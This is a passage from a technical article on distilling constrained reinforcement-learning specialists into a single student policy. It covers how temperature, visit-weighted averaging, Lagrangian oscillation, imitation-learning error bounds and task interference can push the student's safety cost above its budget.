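| Softmax, temperature 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

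At policy distillation's temperature of 0.01, lowering λ by about 2 per cent, from 1.011 to 0.99, raises the target's cost from exactly the budget to almost three times the budget. At Actor-Mimic's temperature of 1, the cost is twice the budget in all three columns, and λ would have to be about 2.1 to bring it down to the budget of 0.25. So a λ that is right for the specialist isn't necessarily right for the target.

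The sensitivity can be greater with more steps. For problems with one constraint and costs between 0 and 1, Lu and colleagues prove that a change of Δ in λ changes the log-probability of any action by at most 2Δ/(τ(1 − γ)), where τ is the temperature. With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, a change of only 0.001 in λ could change a log-probability by up to 20, which changes the probability by a factor of nearly 500 million. Real changes will usually be far smaller than this worst case, but the theorem can't rule out large ones at the temperatures people use for distillation.

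Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, call the underlying mistake the "scalarization fallacy". Fixing λ at its best value and training an ordinary agent on reward minus λ times cost can fail when the CMDP needs a random policy. At the best λ, the right random policy maximises the combined reward, but so do policies that break the budget and others that give up reward unnecessarily.

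Moskovitz and colleagues also tested agents with a fixed multiplier, set to the average of the final values from ordinary Lagrangian runs, on simulated robots with limits on height, speed or joint torque. On every task, these agents finished with a lower score than agents trained by their own method, where the score was reward minus a weighted penalty for exceeding the limit. The fallacy does less harm when a limit is extreme, because then either reward or cost dominates and the best policy is nearly deterministic. According to Moskovitz and colleagues, the creators of one widely used set of limits chose extreme values to avoid unstable training. A distillation method that removed randomness could look harmless on such a benchmark but fail with a moderate limit.

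A specialist that outputs probabilities, such as one trained with a Lagrangian version of PPO, avoids the problem if the algorithm copies the probabilities unchanged. Applying a temperature other than 1 brings the problem back. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and renormalises them, which turns a 0.25 probability of taking the risk into 0.10, so the student stays within budget but earns less. If the budget is 0.75 and the specialist uses all of it, the same temperature raises the probability to 0.90, and the student exceeds its budget. Temperatures above 1 have the opposite effect, so a temperature of 2 turns a probability of 0.25 into 0.37. For constrained specialists, the temperature should be 1 and should be applied to the specialist's own log-probabilities, not its Q-values.

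### One policy averaged over several tasks

A task-blind student faces a different problem, because several specialists may give it conflicting targets for the same state. The best-fitting student learns some kind of average of these targets, and its constraint cost depends on how the algorithm weights the specialists.

Distral's centroid policy, the shared policy that best fits all the task policies, weights each of them by how often it visits the state. Suppose the tasks have the same dynamics, start states, discount factor and cost function. It is then possible to calculate the centroid's cost exactly. The calculation follows from the standard theory of occupancy measures and is not a finding of the Distral paper:

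1. The occupancy measure x of any policy satisfies a flow equation in every state s′: Σ_a x(s′,a) = (1 − γ)ρ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s,a) x(s,a). The agent is in s′ either because it started there or because it arrived from somewhere else.
2. The equation is linear, so if the occupancy measures x_1, …, x_n of the specialists satisfy it, their mean x̄ does too.
3. Any non-negative x that satisfies the equation in every state is the occupancy measure of some policy. Ding and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both use this fact, and they recover the policy as π(a|s) = x(s,a) / Σ_b x(s,b).
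4. Putting x̄ into that formula gives the centroid policy π_0, so x̄ is the occupancy measure of π_0.
5. Expected cost is Z times the average of C under the occupancy measure. Hence J_C(π_0) = (1/n) Σ_i J_C(π_i).

The centroid's expected cost is exactly the mean of the specialists' expected costs. Suppose each step in a room costs 1 and γ is 0.9. One specialist never leaves the room, so its expected cost is 10. The other leaves for good on its first step, so its cost is 1. The first specialist accounts for 10 of the 11 discounted visits to the room, so the centroid stays with probability 10/11 at each step. Its expected cost is 5.5, the mean of 10 and 1.

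If every specialist is within the same budget, the centroid is too. If the budgets differ, the centroid can exceed the strictest one. For example, if two specialists have costs of 0.5 and 0.1, each exactly at its own budget, the centroid has a cost of 0.3, which is within the first budget but three times the second. Giving the stricter task more weight in the training data reduces the excess, but the centroid meets the budget of 0.1 only if the other specialist has no weight.

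The assumptions matter, and many sets of tasks don't meet them:

- **Different costs.** In the fork example from the first section, each specialist has a cost of 0 on its own task and would have a cost of 10 on the other. The centroid has a cost of 5 on both, against budgets of 4.
- **Different dynamics.** Teh and colleagues allow the dynamics to differ between tasks. Imagine that a robot runs on a dry floor and walks on an icy one, and that its sensors can't tell the floors apart. Both specialists have a cost of 0, but the centroid sometimes runs on ice.
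- **Fixed-length episodes.** If an episode always stops after a set number of steps, as in Safety Gym, the calculation is exact only for a policy that knows how much time is left. In the room example with two undiscounted steps, the specialists cost 2 and 1, and a centroid without a clock costs 1.67 rather than 1.5.

The weighting by visits is essential too. Teh and colleagues also describe the centroid as the plain average of the task policies in each state, (1/n) Σ_i π_i(a|s). This matches the visit-weighted average only where all the task policies visit the state equally often. Where the two differ, the plain average can be much more dangerous.

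A vehicle on a circular track moves left or right at each step, and reversing direction has a cost of 1. The state includes the previous move. One specialist always goes left and the other always goes right, so both have a cost of 0. The plain average chooses left or right with equal probability in every state. After the first step it reverses half the time, so its expected cost over 100 steps is 49.5. The visit-weighted centroid picks a direction at random on the first step and then keeps to it, because only the left-going specialist visits states in which the previous move was left, and likewise for right. It therefore never reverses, and its cost is 0.

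The plain average in effect tosses a coin at every step to choose left or right, while the centroid, which weights the average by visits, behaves as if it had tossed one coin at the start of the episode. The centroid can do this only if it sees the previous move. Without that input, the left-going and right-going states look the same, and the centroid also reverses half the time. Distral's shared policy had that input in the grid world, so it could keep its direction in the corridor. For the 3D environments, Teh and colleagues gave their networks a recurrent layer, which can carry such information forward from earlier steps.

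A plain average can arise without anyone choosing it. A task-blind student behaves the same way on every task. If it generates its own training data and the tasks share dynamics and start states, it visits any given state equally often on every task. All the specialists then label that state equally often, so the best fit is their plain average. Czarnecki and colleagues found student-generated data more efficient when there was one teacher, but it is the wrong choice for the vehicle on the track, where data from the specialists' own episodes would give a cost of 0. Actor-Mimic avoids the problem because its Atari games all look different.

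The order of the KL divergence also changes the average. With the teacher first, as in policy distillation and Actor-Mimic, the best fit to several conflicting labels is their ordinary mean. With the student first, as in multi-teacher on-policy distillation, it is their geometric mean, rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose one specialist takes a risky action with probability 0.9 and a stricter one takes it with probability 0.001. With equal weights, the ordinary mean is 0.45 and the rescaled geometric mean is about 0.09. The student-first order therefore gives a much lower probability when either specialist almost rules out an action, though 0.09 would still be far too high for a budget of 0.01. It doesn't help on the circular track, where the specialists disagree symmetrically and both orders give 0.5.

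Even routine smoothing can put unsafe actions into the target. In the grid world, Teh and colleagues added one imaginary visit for each of the five actions in every state to keep the estimate of the shared policy stable. If the task policies had passed through a state nine times and gone left every time, the shared policy would go left there with probability 10/14, or 0.71, and take each of the other actions with probability 0.07. This does little harm when a wrong move loses a fraction of a reward point, but next to a hazard it can add an unsafe action that no specialist ever took.

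With continuous actions, such as steering angles, a student can hit an obstacle that both specialists almost always avoid. Suppose one specialist passes the obstacle on the left by steering about 30 degrees to the left, and the other passes it on the right by steering about 30 degrees to the right. Each specialist's steering angle follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and the vehicle hits the obstacle if it steers within 10 degrees of straight ahead. Each specialist then hits it about 3 times in 100,000. A student that outputs a single angle and is trained to minimise squared error steers straight ahead and hits it every time. If the student outputs a bell curve instead, the best fit to both specialists is centred on straight ahead with a standard deviation of about 30 degrees, so the vehicle hits the obstacle 26 per cent of the time. This can't happen with discrete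 actions, because if neither specialist ever goes straight, averaging their action probabilities gives going straight a probability of zero. A student avoids the problem if its output can have two separate peaks or if it has a task label.

### Which policy counts as the specialist?

So far we have assumed that the specialists stay within budget. Whether this is true depends on which policy the team saved. Lagrangian training produces a long sequence of policies, and many of its guarantees apply to the sequence as a whole, not to the last policy.

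In the example of the single risky decision, suppose the agent always takes the best action for the current λ. While λ is below 1, it takes the risk, the cost is 1, and each update raises λ by 0.75 times the step size. Once λ is above 1, it plays safe, the cost is 0, and each update lowers λ by 0.25 times the step size. In the long run, there is one risky policy for every three safe ones. Their average cost is 0.25, exactly the budget, but each individual policy has a cost of either 0 or 1. A team that stopped training at an arbitrary moment and kept the latest policy would have a one-in-four chance of keeping a specialist with four times the permitted cost.

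Deep networks behave similarly. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to move forward while keeping its height below a limit. The learning curves looked steady when averaged over several runs, but within a single run the agent switched between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground, which met the limit but did not move it forward. In a game where a paddle has to catch falling balls without spending too long on the left side, the ordinary Lagrangian agent alternated between staying too long on the left and ignoring the balls that fell there.

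The traditional guarantee applies to the mixture policy, which picks one of the saved policies at random. Lu and colleagues object that this requires storing every policy from training, any one of which may violate the constraint badly. A mixture is also awkward to distil. Copying only the last policy loses the guarantee, and averaging the network parameters does not work in general. Moskovitz and colleagues found that parameter averaging failed to converge on a problem with only two states, although averaging had worked when they represented the policy as a table.

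A team could do better by recording whole episodes from a random sample of the policies saved during one specialist's training, pooling the data, and fitting a single policy to the pool. The saved policies all share the same dynamics, start states, discount and cost, so by the centroid calculation, an exact fit would have the mixture's expected cost. Averaging causes trouble between tasks with different budgets, but here the guarantee is for the average. Ding and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm that similarly builds a single policy from a weighted average of occupancy measures and has a guarantee for that policy.

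The result would still be undesirable in some applications. For the walker, a policy fitted to the pool might meet the height limit only on average, by lying down in some episodes and walking upright in others. Its expected cost would be within budget, but it would not have learned to walk in a crouch.

A mixture can also be useful when one policy is known to be safe. Ni and Kamgarpour start with a policy that satisfies the constraint and gradually give more weight to a better-rewarded candidate that may not. If the agent chooses between the two once per episode, the expected cost is the weighted average of their expected costs. If the safe policy costs 0.05, the candidate costs 0.40 and the budget is 0.10, the agent can use the candidate in up to one episode in seven. As on the circular track, choosing again at every step could give a very different cost.

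The cleaner solution is to train the specialist with a method whose guarantee applies to the final policy itself (a last-iterate guarantee). Moskovitz and colleagues' ReLOAD replaces the current gradient in each update with twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which damps the swings in both the policy and λ. A walker trained this way learned to move forward on its knees, within the height limit. The convergence proof covers updates to the occupancy measure but not the deep-network version.

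Several papers from 2026 reach similar guarantees by adding a reward for randomness, so that each value of λ has a single best policy instead of several tied ones. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, prove such a guarantee for agents that learn while exploring. In a synthetic test, their method was stable, while the version without the added reward swung more widely. Lu and colleagues prove that their algorithm reaches a policy within ε of both the best reward and the constraint, and that the number of updates needed grows roughly as 1/ε^3.5. Making ε ten times smaller takes about 3,000 times as many updates. Their experiments used problems with at most 25 states, and they chose each method's settings by a search that favoured runs ending within 0.001 of the constraint, so the results show what careful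 tuning can achieve.

With these methods, it is safer to copy the specialist's probabilities than to rebuild the distillation target from its Q-values. In the single-decision example, a specialist trained with a temperature of 0.01 would settle at λ = 1.011, the only entry in the table that is exactly on budget. That λ is correct only for that temperature, so rebuilding the target with a temperature of 1 would double the cost.

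The same research group has a second method for larger problems. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. With neural networks on Safety-Gymnasium, a set of robot tasks similar to Safety Gym, the method performed about as well as the Lagrangian version of PPO. The proofs cover only simpler kinds of policy, so they don't remove the need to measure the cost of the exact neural-network policy that the student will copy.

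Even a last-iterate guarantee normally allows a violation of up to ε. Ding and colleagues point out that tightening the constraint during training can remove this violation. For a task with a budget of 25, a team could train the specialist to a limit of 23. If the specialist exceeded that limit by 1, it would still be 1 unit under the real budget, which leaves some room for the student's mistakes.

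## How much cost can imperfect copying add?

A trained student nearly always differs a little from its specialist. Suppose a Safety Gym task has 1,000 steps per episode and a budget of 25 unsafe steps, all of which the specialist uses. If the student chooses a different action on 0.1 per cent of steps, it disagrees with the specialist once per episode on average. Its added cost could be close to zero or several hundred unsafe steps, depending on where the disagreements happen and what follows them.

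### The cost of one wrong action

Suppose the student takes action a in state s and the specialist then takes over for the rest of the episode. The cost advantage A_C(s,a) is the expected cost in this case minus the expected cost if the specialist had acted from s onwards, so a positive advantage is bad, unlike with rewards. If accelerating near a hazard leads to five extra unsafe steps on average before the specialist steers clear, its cost advantage is 5.

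The performance-difference identity expresses the student's added cost in terms of these advantages:

J_C(π_S) − J_C(π_i) = E[ Σ_t γ^t A_C(s_t, a_t) ]

The left side is the added cost. The right side adds up the cost advantages of the student's actions, averaged over episodes in which the student acts. Without discounting, γ is 1 and A_C also depends on how many steps remain.

The identity follows from replacing the specialist with the student one step at a time. If the student acts for the first t steps and the specialist acts for the rest, then t = 0 gives the specialist's policy and t = 1,000 gives the student's. Each time t goes up by one, the student makes one more decision, and the expected cost changes by the average cost advantage of that decision. The 1,000 changes add up to the difference in expected cost between the two policies.

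The specialist's actions have an average cost advantage of zero in every state, so a state adds no extra cost if the student matches the specialist there. In the braking example from the first section, the student accelerated with probability 0.1 instead of 0.001. If accelerating costs 5 more than braking, each visit to that state adds about 0.5 (0.099 × 5) to the student's expected cost.

### A bound that uses only the specialist's states

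The identity averages over the states that the student visits, and a team that has recorded only the specialist's episodes doesn't have those states. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, derive a bound that doesn't need them. They wanted to train a policy in small steps and to know, before running each new policy, how much the cost could rise. If the specialist is the old policy and the student is the new one, their theorem limits the student's added cost.

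The derivation has three steps:

1. Let g(s) be the average cost advantage of the student's actions in state s. By the identity, the added cost is 1/(1 − γ) times the average of g over the student's states.
2. Replace the student's states with the specialist's. This changes the average by at most M, the largest absolute value of g in any state, times the total difference between the two state distributions.
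3. The state distributions differ only because the policies chose different actions earlier. Let D(s) be the total variation distance between the two policies in s, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. The total difference between the state distributions is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average of D over the specialist's states.

Together these give

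J_C(π_S) − J_C(π_i) ≤ 1/(1 − γ) · E[ g(s) + (2γM/(1 − γ)) D(s) ]

where s now comes from the specialist's episodes. The average of D is at most the square root of half the average KL divergence, in either order. A distillation loss measured on the specialist's states therefore gives a limit on the part of the bound that contains D.

In the example, a discount of 0.999 makes 1/(1 − γ) equal to 1,000, roughly matching a 1,000-step episode. If every wrong action has a cost advantage of 5, the term with g contributes 5 and the term with D contributes 1,998M. The bound is about 15 if the student errs equally often in every state, because M is then 0.001 × 5 = 0.005. If the student errs 20 per cent of the time in some state, M is 1 and the bound is about 2,000, which is more than an episode can cost. Because M covers every state, however rarely visited, a single bad state can make the bound useless.

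The bound is also very loose for the algorithm it came from. With the settings that Achiam and colleagues used in their experiments (a discount of 0.995 and a limit of 0.01 on the average KL divergence per update), one update could in theory exceed the budget by about 5,600M. Even if M were only 0.01, the excess would be 56, while the budgets in one of their two groups of tasks were 5 and 10. The measured cost stayed close to the budget on all tasks, partly because the algorithm measures the cost again before every update and corrects any excess, which ordinary distillation does not do.

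### Why errors can grow with the square of the episode length

Behaviour cloning trains a student on an expert's recorded episodes, and policy distillation on the teacher's states is a version of it. Let ε be the share of the specialist's states in which the student chooses a different action, and T the number of steps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates an earlier result that the added cost is at most εT². In the example, this bound is 0.001 × 1,000² = 1,000. An episode can't cost more than 1,000 anyway, so the bound doesn't narrow the range of possible costs.

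One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the student can disagree with the specialist, since the probability that an episode contains a disagreement is at most εT. The other comes from the steps after a disagreement, all of which could be unsafe because the student may be in a state unlike any in its training data.

For example, suppose that driving in the left lane of a two-lane road costs 1 per step and driving in the right lane costs 0. The specialist always drives in the right lane and would return to it at once from the left. Its recorded episodes contain no examples of moving back, so a student could fit the data just as well by learning the rule "stay in your lane". If the student also changes lane by mistake on 0.1 per cent of steps, the probability that it is in the left lane after t steps is (1 − 0.998^t)/2. Over a 1,000-step episode, this gives 284 unsafe steps on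 average. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem with the same formula as evidence that the quadratic growth is real.

### Training on the student's own states

If the student in the left lane had learned to move back, each mistake would have led to about one unsafe step, and its added cost would have been about 1 instead of 284. Ross and colleagues turn this into a second bound. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the expected cost if the specialist takes over afterwards, and measure ε on the states the student itself visits. The added cost is then at most uεT. This follows from the identity because each of the T decisions adds at most u times the probability that the student disagrees with the specialist.

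With u = 5, the bound for the example is 5 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 5. A specialist exactly at its budget of 25 could therefore produce a student with a cost of 30, which is 20 per cent over budget.

To make ε small on the student's own states, Ross and colleagues propose an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Record episodes of the specialist and train a first student on them.
2. Let the student act, and have the specialist label each state with the action it would have taken.
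3. Add the labelled states to all the earlier data and train the next student on the whole set.
4. Repeat, and keep the student that does best on validation data.

Actor-Mimic collects its data in much the same way.

The guarantee for DAgger is that at least one student in the sequence has an added cost of at most uTε_N plus a constant, where ε_N is the loss of the best available student on all the states collected. It comes with several conditions:

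- **Loss function.** The loss must be at least 1 on average wherever the student always disagrees, and it must be strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum). The loss of a deep network isn't convex in its parameters.
- **Training rounds.** With unlimited data in each round, the number of rounds grows roughly as uT, which is 5,000 in the example. With only a few episodes per round, it grows as u²T², or 25 million.
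- **The constant.** It doesn't grow with T, so it hardly matters when comparing growth rates. But a constant of 3 would still put a specialist at 25 over its budget.
- **Recovery.** The bound is only useful if u is small. If a robot that falls over stays in a hazard until the episode ends, u is close to T and the bound is εT² again.

The last condition depends on the specialist as well as the environment, because u is defined on the assumption that the specialist takes over. Czarnecki and colleagues point out that a teacher may have learned during training to handle states that it now rarely visits. A Lagrangian specialist probably reached unsafe states early in training, while λ was still low. Its final expected cost doesn't show whether it can still recover from them, so a team should test this by starting the specialist in unsafe states.

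DAgger also requires a partly trained student to act in the environment. This is harmless in simulation but can be dangerous on a real robot. Some versions let the expert take over when the student gets into trouble, as Pua and Khadiv (2024) did with a simulated four-legged robot in *Safe Learning of Locomotion Skills from MPC*.

### When cloning does better, and when it does worse

Quadratic growth is the worst case for cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows when to expect it by counting the episodes in which the student and specialist disagree, instead of the steps. If the specialist always takes the same action in a given state, the added cost is at most the share of episodes with any disagreement times the largest possible cost of an episode. This share is the same whether the specialist or the student acts, because both follow the same path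 until they first disagree.

An average of one disagreement per episode can therefore give a bound close to 1,000, if nearly every episode contains one, or a bound of 10, if one episode in 100 contains 100 of them and the rest contain none. Both shares are worth measuring, and recorded episodes of the specialist are enough for that.

Foster and colleagues also show that the choice of loss matters. Their students minimise the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the specialist's action. With n recorded episodes, the bound on the gap between student and specialist shrinks in proportion to 1/n, without the extra factor of T that appears when the loss only counts wrong actions. In tests on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider, with rewards rescaled so that longer episodes did not earn more in total, the gap did not grow with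 episode length. It grew on a third task, closing brackets in the right order, because longer sequences need a more complex policy.

Even this guarantee requires a lot of data. Suppose a team chooses its student from a million candidate policies and wants 95 per cent confidence that the added cost is at most 5. The formula then gives about 28,000 recorded episodes, or 28 million labelled states, and a neural network can represent far more than a million policies.

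Training on the student's own states compares better if the team counts labelled states. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) analyses a version of DAgger that collects one label per round. For the same million policies, with u = 5, its guarantee needs only about 20,000 labels. The measured advantage was much smaller. In tests on four simulated robot tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the method matched or beat cloning on several of them with half as many labels. In distillation, the specialist is a network that can easily label any number of states, so needing fewer labels matters less than it would with a human expert.

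Both guarantees assume a deterministic specialist, but a constrained specialist may need to randomise. Foster and colleagues prove that with random experts the gap may shrink only in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times the data. Letting the student act does not remove this limit. Experts whose episode totals vary little are easier to copy, which is another reason to avoid specialists that alternate between very safe and very high-cost episodes. However, the proof assumes that the student sees only the actions the expert took. Distillation can use all of a specialist network's action probabilities, so it may need less data than this result suggests.

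Another assumption is that the student can represent the specialist's policy. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study the case where it can't. They use squared Hellinger distance to measure how far the student's distribution over whole episodes is from the expert's. Any training loss that sums errors over steps, including those used in DAgger-style methods, can produce a student whose squared distance is about T times that of the best available student.

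Suppose the best available student has a squared distance of 0.00001. Ignoring constants, its added cost is then at most about 3. Training could instead settle on a student with a squared distance of 0.01, which raises the limit to 100. This is more likely when the network is too small or has to serve several tasks at once.

The results so far also depend on discrete actions, which let the student match the specialist exactly on most steps. A student that outputs a steering angle or a motor torque is slightly wrong on every step, so ε is 1 and the uεT bound for the example rises to 5,000. The size of the errors then matters rather than how often they occur, and small errors can grow. A deviation that grows by 1 per cent per step is about 21,000 times larger after 1,000 steps.

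Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a student's error can grow exponentially with episode length even in stable systems, where the effect of a single push dies out quickly. They construct pairs of systems that a student cannot tell apart using the expert's data. A student that copies the expert well enough on those data will make at least one of the two systems unstable, which causes the exponential growth. This holds for any student that learns only from the expert's episodes and whose policy is a smooth, deterministic function of the current state.

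In a simulation of such a system, ordinary cloning drifted far from the expert's path. Students that could represent several distinct choices of action did better, and those that also committed to four or eight actions at a time did better still. Over a long run, applying no control beat every trained student. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that cloning works well if the expert's data cover a wide enough range of states around its usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops the same two remedies, committing to several actions at once and collecting more varied data. Data coverage is an important concern when distilling robot policies, because a specialist that reliably avoids hazards will produce particularly narrow data.

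### When the errors fall in the dangerous states

An average error rate hides the location of the errors. Suppose each episode in the example passes through five hazardous states, where a wrong action adds 5 to the expected cost, while wrong actions elsewhere add nothing. Here are two students that both disagree with the specialist on 0.1 per cent of steps:

| | Errors spread evenly | Errors only in hazardous states |
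|---|---|---|
| Error rate in hazardous states | 0.1% | 20% |
| Error rate elsewhere | 0.1% | 0 |
| Wrong actions per episode | 1 | 1 |
| Average KL divergence, specialist first | 0.0010 | 0.0011 |
| Bound from uεT | 5 | 5 |
| Actual added cost | 0.025 | 5 |

The student that errs only in hazardous states adds 200 times as much cost as the other student, although their training losses are almost the same. It makes a dangerous mistake in about two-thirds of its episodes.

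Errors could easily concentrate in hazardous states. These states make up only 0.5 per cent of the training data here, so errors in them add little to the student's training loss. They are also harder to learn, because a small change in position can call for a completely different action. More data from ordinary driving would reduce the average error without fixing the errors in hazardous states.

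A team can use the identity to better estimate the added cost if it has a cost critic, a network that estimates the specialist's future cost after each action. Many constrained training methods also produce one. The team uses the critic to estimate the cost advantage of each action the student takes, then adds these estimates up over the student's episodes. The individual estimates show which states the added cost comes from. The critic may be inaccurate in states that the specialist rarely visits, so this does not replace measuring the student's cost directly.

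The same information could help in training. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which a student matches the expert's return after a few episodes if the expert provides the value of each action, but needs far more if the expert provides only its own action. The advantage appears only when the student generates the episodes. Their example concerns reward, but cost values could help in the same way.

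Errors can also lower cost. In the route example from the first section, the fast route costs 40 and the slow one 10. A student that takes the fast route 40 per cent of the time instead of half has an average cost of 22, which is three below budget, but it also earns less reward. The uεT bound does not include these reductions, because it counts every disagreement as maximally harmful.

Copying errors won't necessarily cancel out, though. In a state where the specialist brakes 99.9 per cent of the time, the student can hardly brake more often, so almost any error there makes it less cautious. Errors tend to make the student safer in states where the specialist usually takes a risk for reward. The balance depends on the task, so a team has to measure it.

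### Training specialists to a tighter budget

A budget is binding if the specialist would earn more reward with a higher one. Lagrangian specialists tend to finish close to a binding budget, so even a small added cost can put the student over it. If the specialist trains to a budget of 20, the student's cost in the example is at most 25.

Lowering the budget from 25 to 20 reduces reward, and the Lagrange multiplier gives an estimate of the loss. Let λ* be the best multiplier for a budget of 25. *Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs with Provable Fast Global Convergence* (2021) uses in its proofs the standard fact that the best policy within the budget is also a best policy for return minus λ* times cost. A policy with a cost of 20 has a cost term 5λ* smaller than a policy with a cost of 25. Its return must therefore be at least 5λ* lower, or it would beat the best policy on the combined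 objective. By the same reasoning, the loss from moving to a budget of 20 is at most five times the best multiplier for that budget.

Suppose the fast route has a return of 100 and the slow one 40. Switching from the slow route to the fast one adds 60 units of return and 30 units of cost, so λ* is 2. With a budget of 25, the specialist takes each route half the time and gets a return of 70. With a budget of 20, it takes the fast route a third of the time and gets a return of 60, a loss of 5 × 2 = 10. If λ* were 0, the budget would not be binding, and tightening it slightly might not reduce the return. No policy can meet a budget below 10, because even the slow route has a cost of 10.

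The worst-case bounds are little help in choosing the margin. The εT² bound would require a margin of 1,000 on a budget of 25. A more practical approach is to distil once, measure the added cost on each task and retrain the specialist for each task that exceeded its budget. The retrained specialists will behave differently, so the team has to measure again after the second distillation.

No published study appears to compare students distilled from specialists with different safety margins. The closest evidence comes from Achiam and colleagues, who tightened constraints while training ordinary policies. They increased each step's cost by a learned estimate of the probability that the agent would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 to 20 steps. Keeping this larger cost within the limit almost eliminated the small violations of the original constraint. In another test, they started a Lagrangian-style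 method with a multiplier of 1,000 on two simple tasks. The agents met the constraint, but the excessive caution substantially reduced their reward.

Adding cost near hazards may suit distillation better than lowering the budget by a fixed amount. A specialist with a budget of 20 may simply take its usual risks less often. Adding cost near hazards instead encourages the specialist to keep its distance from them. If it passed through three hazardous states per episode instead of five, a student with a 20 per cent error rate in those states would have an added cost of 3 instead of 5.

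## Does sharing one network between tasks add violations?

A student that serves several tasks has one set of parameters, so an update that reduces its copying error on one task can increase the error on another. If the student performs worse on a task than a separate network for that task would have, researchers call this negative transfer. Training normally minimises an average over tasks, which can keep falling while one task gets worse. Tasks can interfere because their gradients conflict, one task's loss outweighs the others, the network is too small, or the student can't tell which task it is performing.

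### Conflicting gradients

The gradient of a task's loss measures how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, and training moves the parameters against the average of the tasks' gradients. *Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) calls two gradients conflicting if their inner product is negative. The small step that most reduces one task's loss then increases the other's.

If a student has two parameters and the gradient of its imitation loss is (4, 1) on task A and (−2, 1) on task B, the inner product of the gradients is −7 and their average is (1, 1). Training therefore lowers both parameters by a small amount η, which reduces task A's loss by 5η and raises task B's by η. The average loss falls by 2η, so the training curve shows an improvement even though task B got worse.

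Task B's constraint cost also rises if the extra error occurs in states where mistakes incur that cost, though later updates can reverse the increase. Conflict between tasks does lasting harm when the student cannot match all the specialists at once, or when training stops before it does.

### One task outweighs the others

In *Beyond Teacher Assignment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in language models. They trained three specialists from the same Qwen3.5 model, one each for mathematics, coding and following instructions, then merged them with multi-teacher on-policy distillation. They repeated the experiment with models of 9, 4 and 2 billion parameters. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on two sets of competition mathematics problems.

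| Model | 9 billion | 4 billion | 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 60.2 | 52.2 | 17.6 |
| Mathematics specialist | 64.6 | 54.2 | 22.1 |
| Student with the mathematics teacher only | 64.2 | 53.9 | 22.1 |
| Student with all three teachers | 59.3 | 50.2 | 17.0 |
| Same, with normalised feedback | 63.3 | 54.0 | 20.7 |

With the mathematics teacher alone, the student nearly matched the specialist. With all three teachers, it scored slightly lower at every size than it had before distillation.

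Li and colleagues traced the problem to the size of the feedback, which is the log-ratio between the teacher's and the student's probabilities. In the first training batch, the standard deviation of the log-ratios for instruction following was 2.3 to 4.4 times the standard deviation across all tasks, while for mathematics it was about half the standard deviation across all tasks. At the start of training, instruction following supplied 94 per cent of the combined gradient in the 4-billion-parameter student, even though the three losses had equal weight.

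Their remedy multiplies the feedback from each domain d by

w_d = σ_all / σ_d

where σ_d is the standard deviation of the log-ratios in that domain and σ_all is the standard deviation over the whole batch. The multiplier has to stay between 0.25 and 4. For instruction following it was at the lower limit in most batches, and for mathematics it was about 1.5 to 2.1. Average scores over six benchmarks rose by 1.2 to 2.4 points. Turning down the instruction-following feedback alone gave most of the improvement at the two smaller sizes, while amplifying mathematics alone gave about half of it in the 4-billion model and little in the 2-billion model. The network was evidently large enough to hold more of the mathematics skill, since rebalancing recovered much of it without adding any parameters.

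Students trained on answers that the specialists had written scored about 3 to 4 points higher on average than the normalised student, although they used a different amount of computation and longer answers.

Li and colleagues measured capability but not constraint cost. If one specialist had a tight cost budget, though, the same imbalance could let the average loss fall without bringing the student closer to that specialist's behaviour.

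Normalising the feedback could weaken the signal against dangerous actions when the specialists are constrained. A cautious specialist gives these actions almost no probability, so the log-ratio is very negative whenever the student takes one. A few such values widen the spread of the task's log-ratios, and the formula then scales down all the feedback for that task. For example, suppose that 1 per cent of the log-ratios on a cautious task are −7, and that its other log-ratios, like all those on a second task, vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the tasks supply equal numbers of steps, the multipliers are 0.72 for the cautious task and 4 for the second. Relative to the second task's feedback, the negative feedback on dangerous actions then has less than a fifth of its previous weight.

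A difference in scale can cause violations even when training works perfectly. *Natural Policy Gradient and Actor Critic Methods for Constrained Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Doan and Romberg, 2024) gives an example with three mazes that have the same layout but different tolls on four bridges. A single policy must navigate all three without an input that identifies the maze. The reward for reaching the goal is 10, 100 or 1,000, and the policy must earn a return of at least 5, 50 or 500, respectively.

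The policy with the highest average return takes the third bridge, because that bridge is the best one in the maze with the largest rewards. In the other two mazes, its toll takes half the reward for reaching the goal, and the small penalties for the other moves bring the return below the limit. The fourth bridge isn't the best in any maze, but taking it meets all three limits, and the constrained algorithm learns to do so. The limits are minimum returns, but reversing the signs turns them into maximum costs.

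The fourth bridge is the only one that suits every maze, but a distilled student would not learn to take it because no specialist uses it. The three specialists take the first, second and third bridges, so a student that copied them with equal weights would take each of those a third of the time.

### When the student doesn't know the task

Zeng and colleagues assume that at least one policy meets every limit with room to spare. This may be false for a task-blind student, as in the fork example from the first section.

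There is a way to check when the tasks share dynamics and start states. Choose a non-negative weight w_i for each task. If every task-blind policy π satisfies

Σ_i w_i J_i(π) > Σ_i w_i d_i

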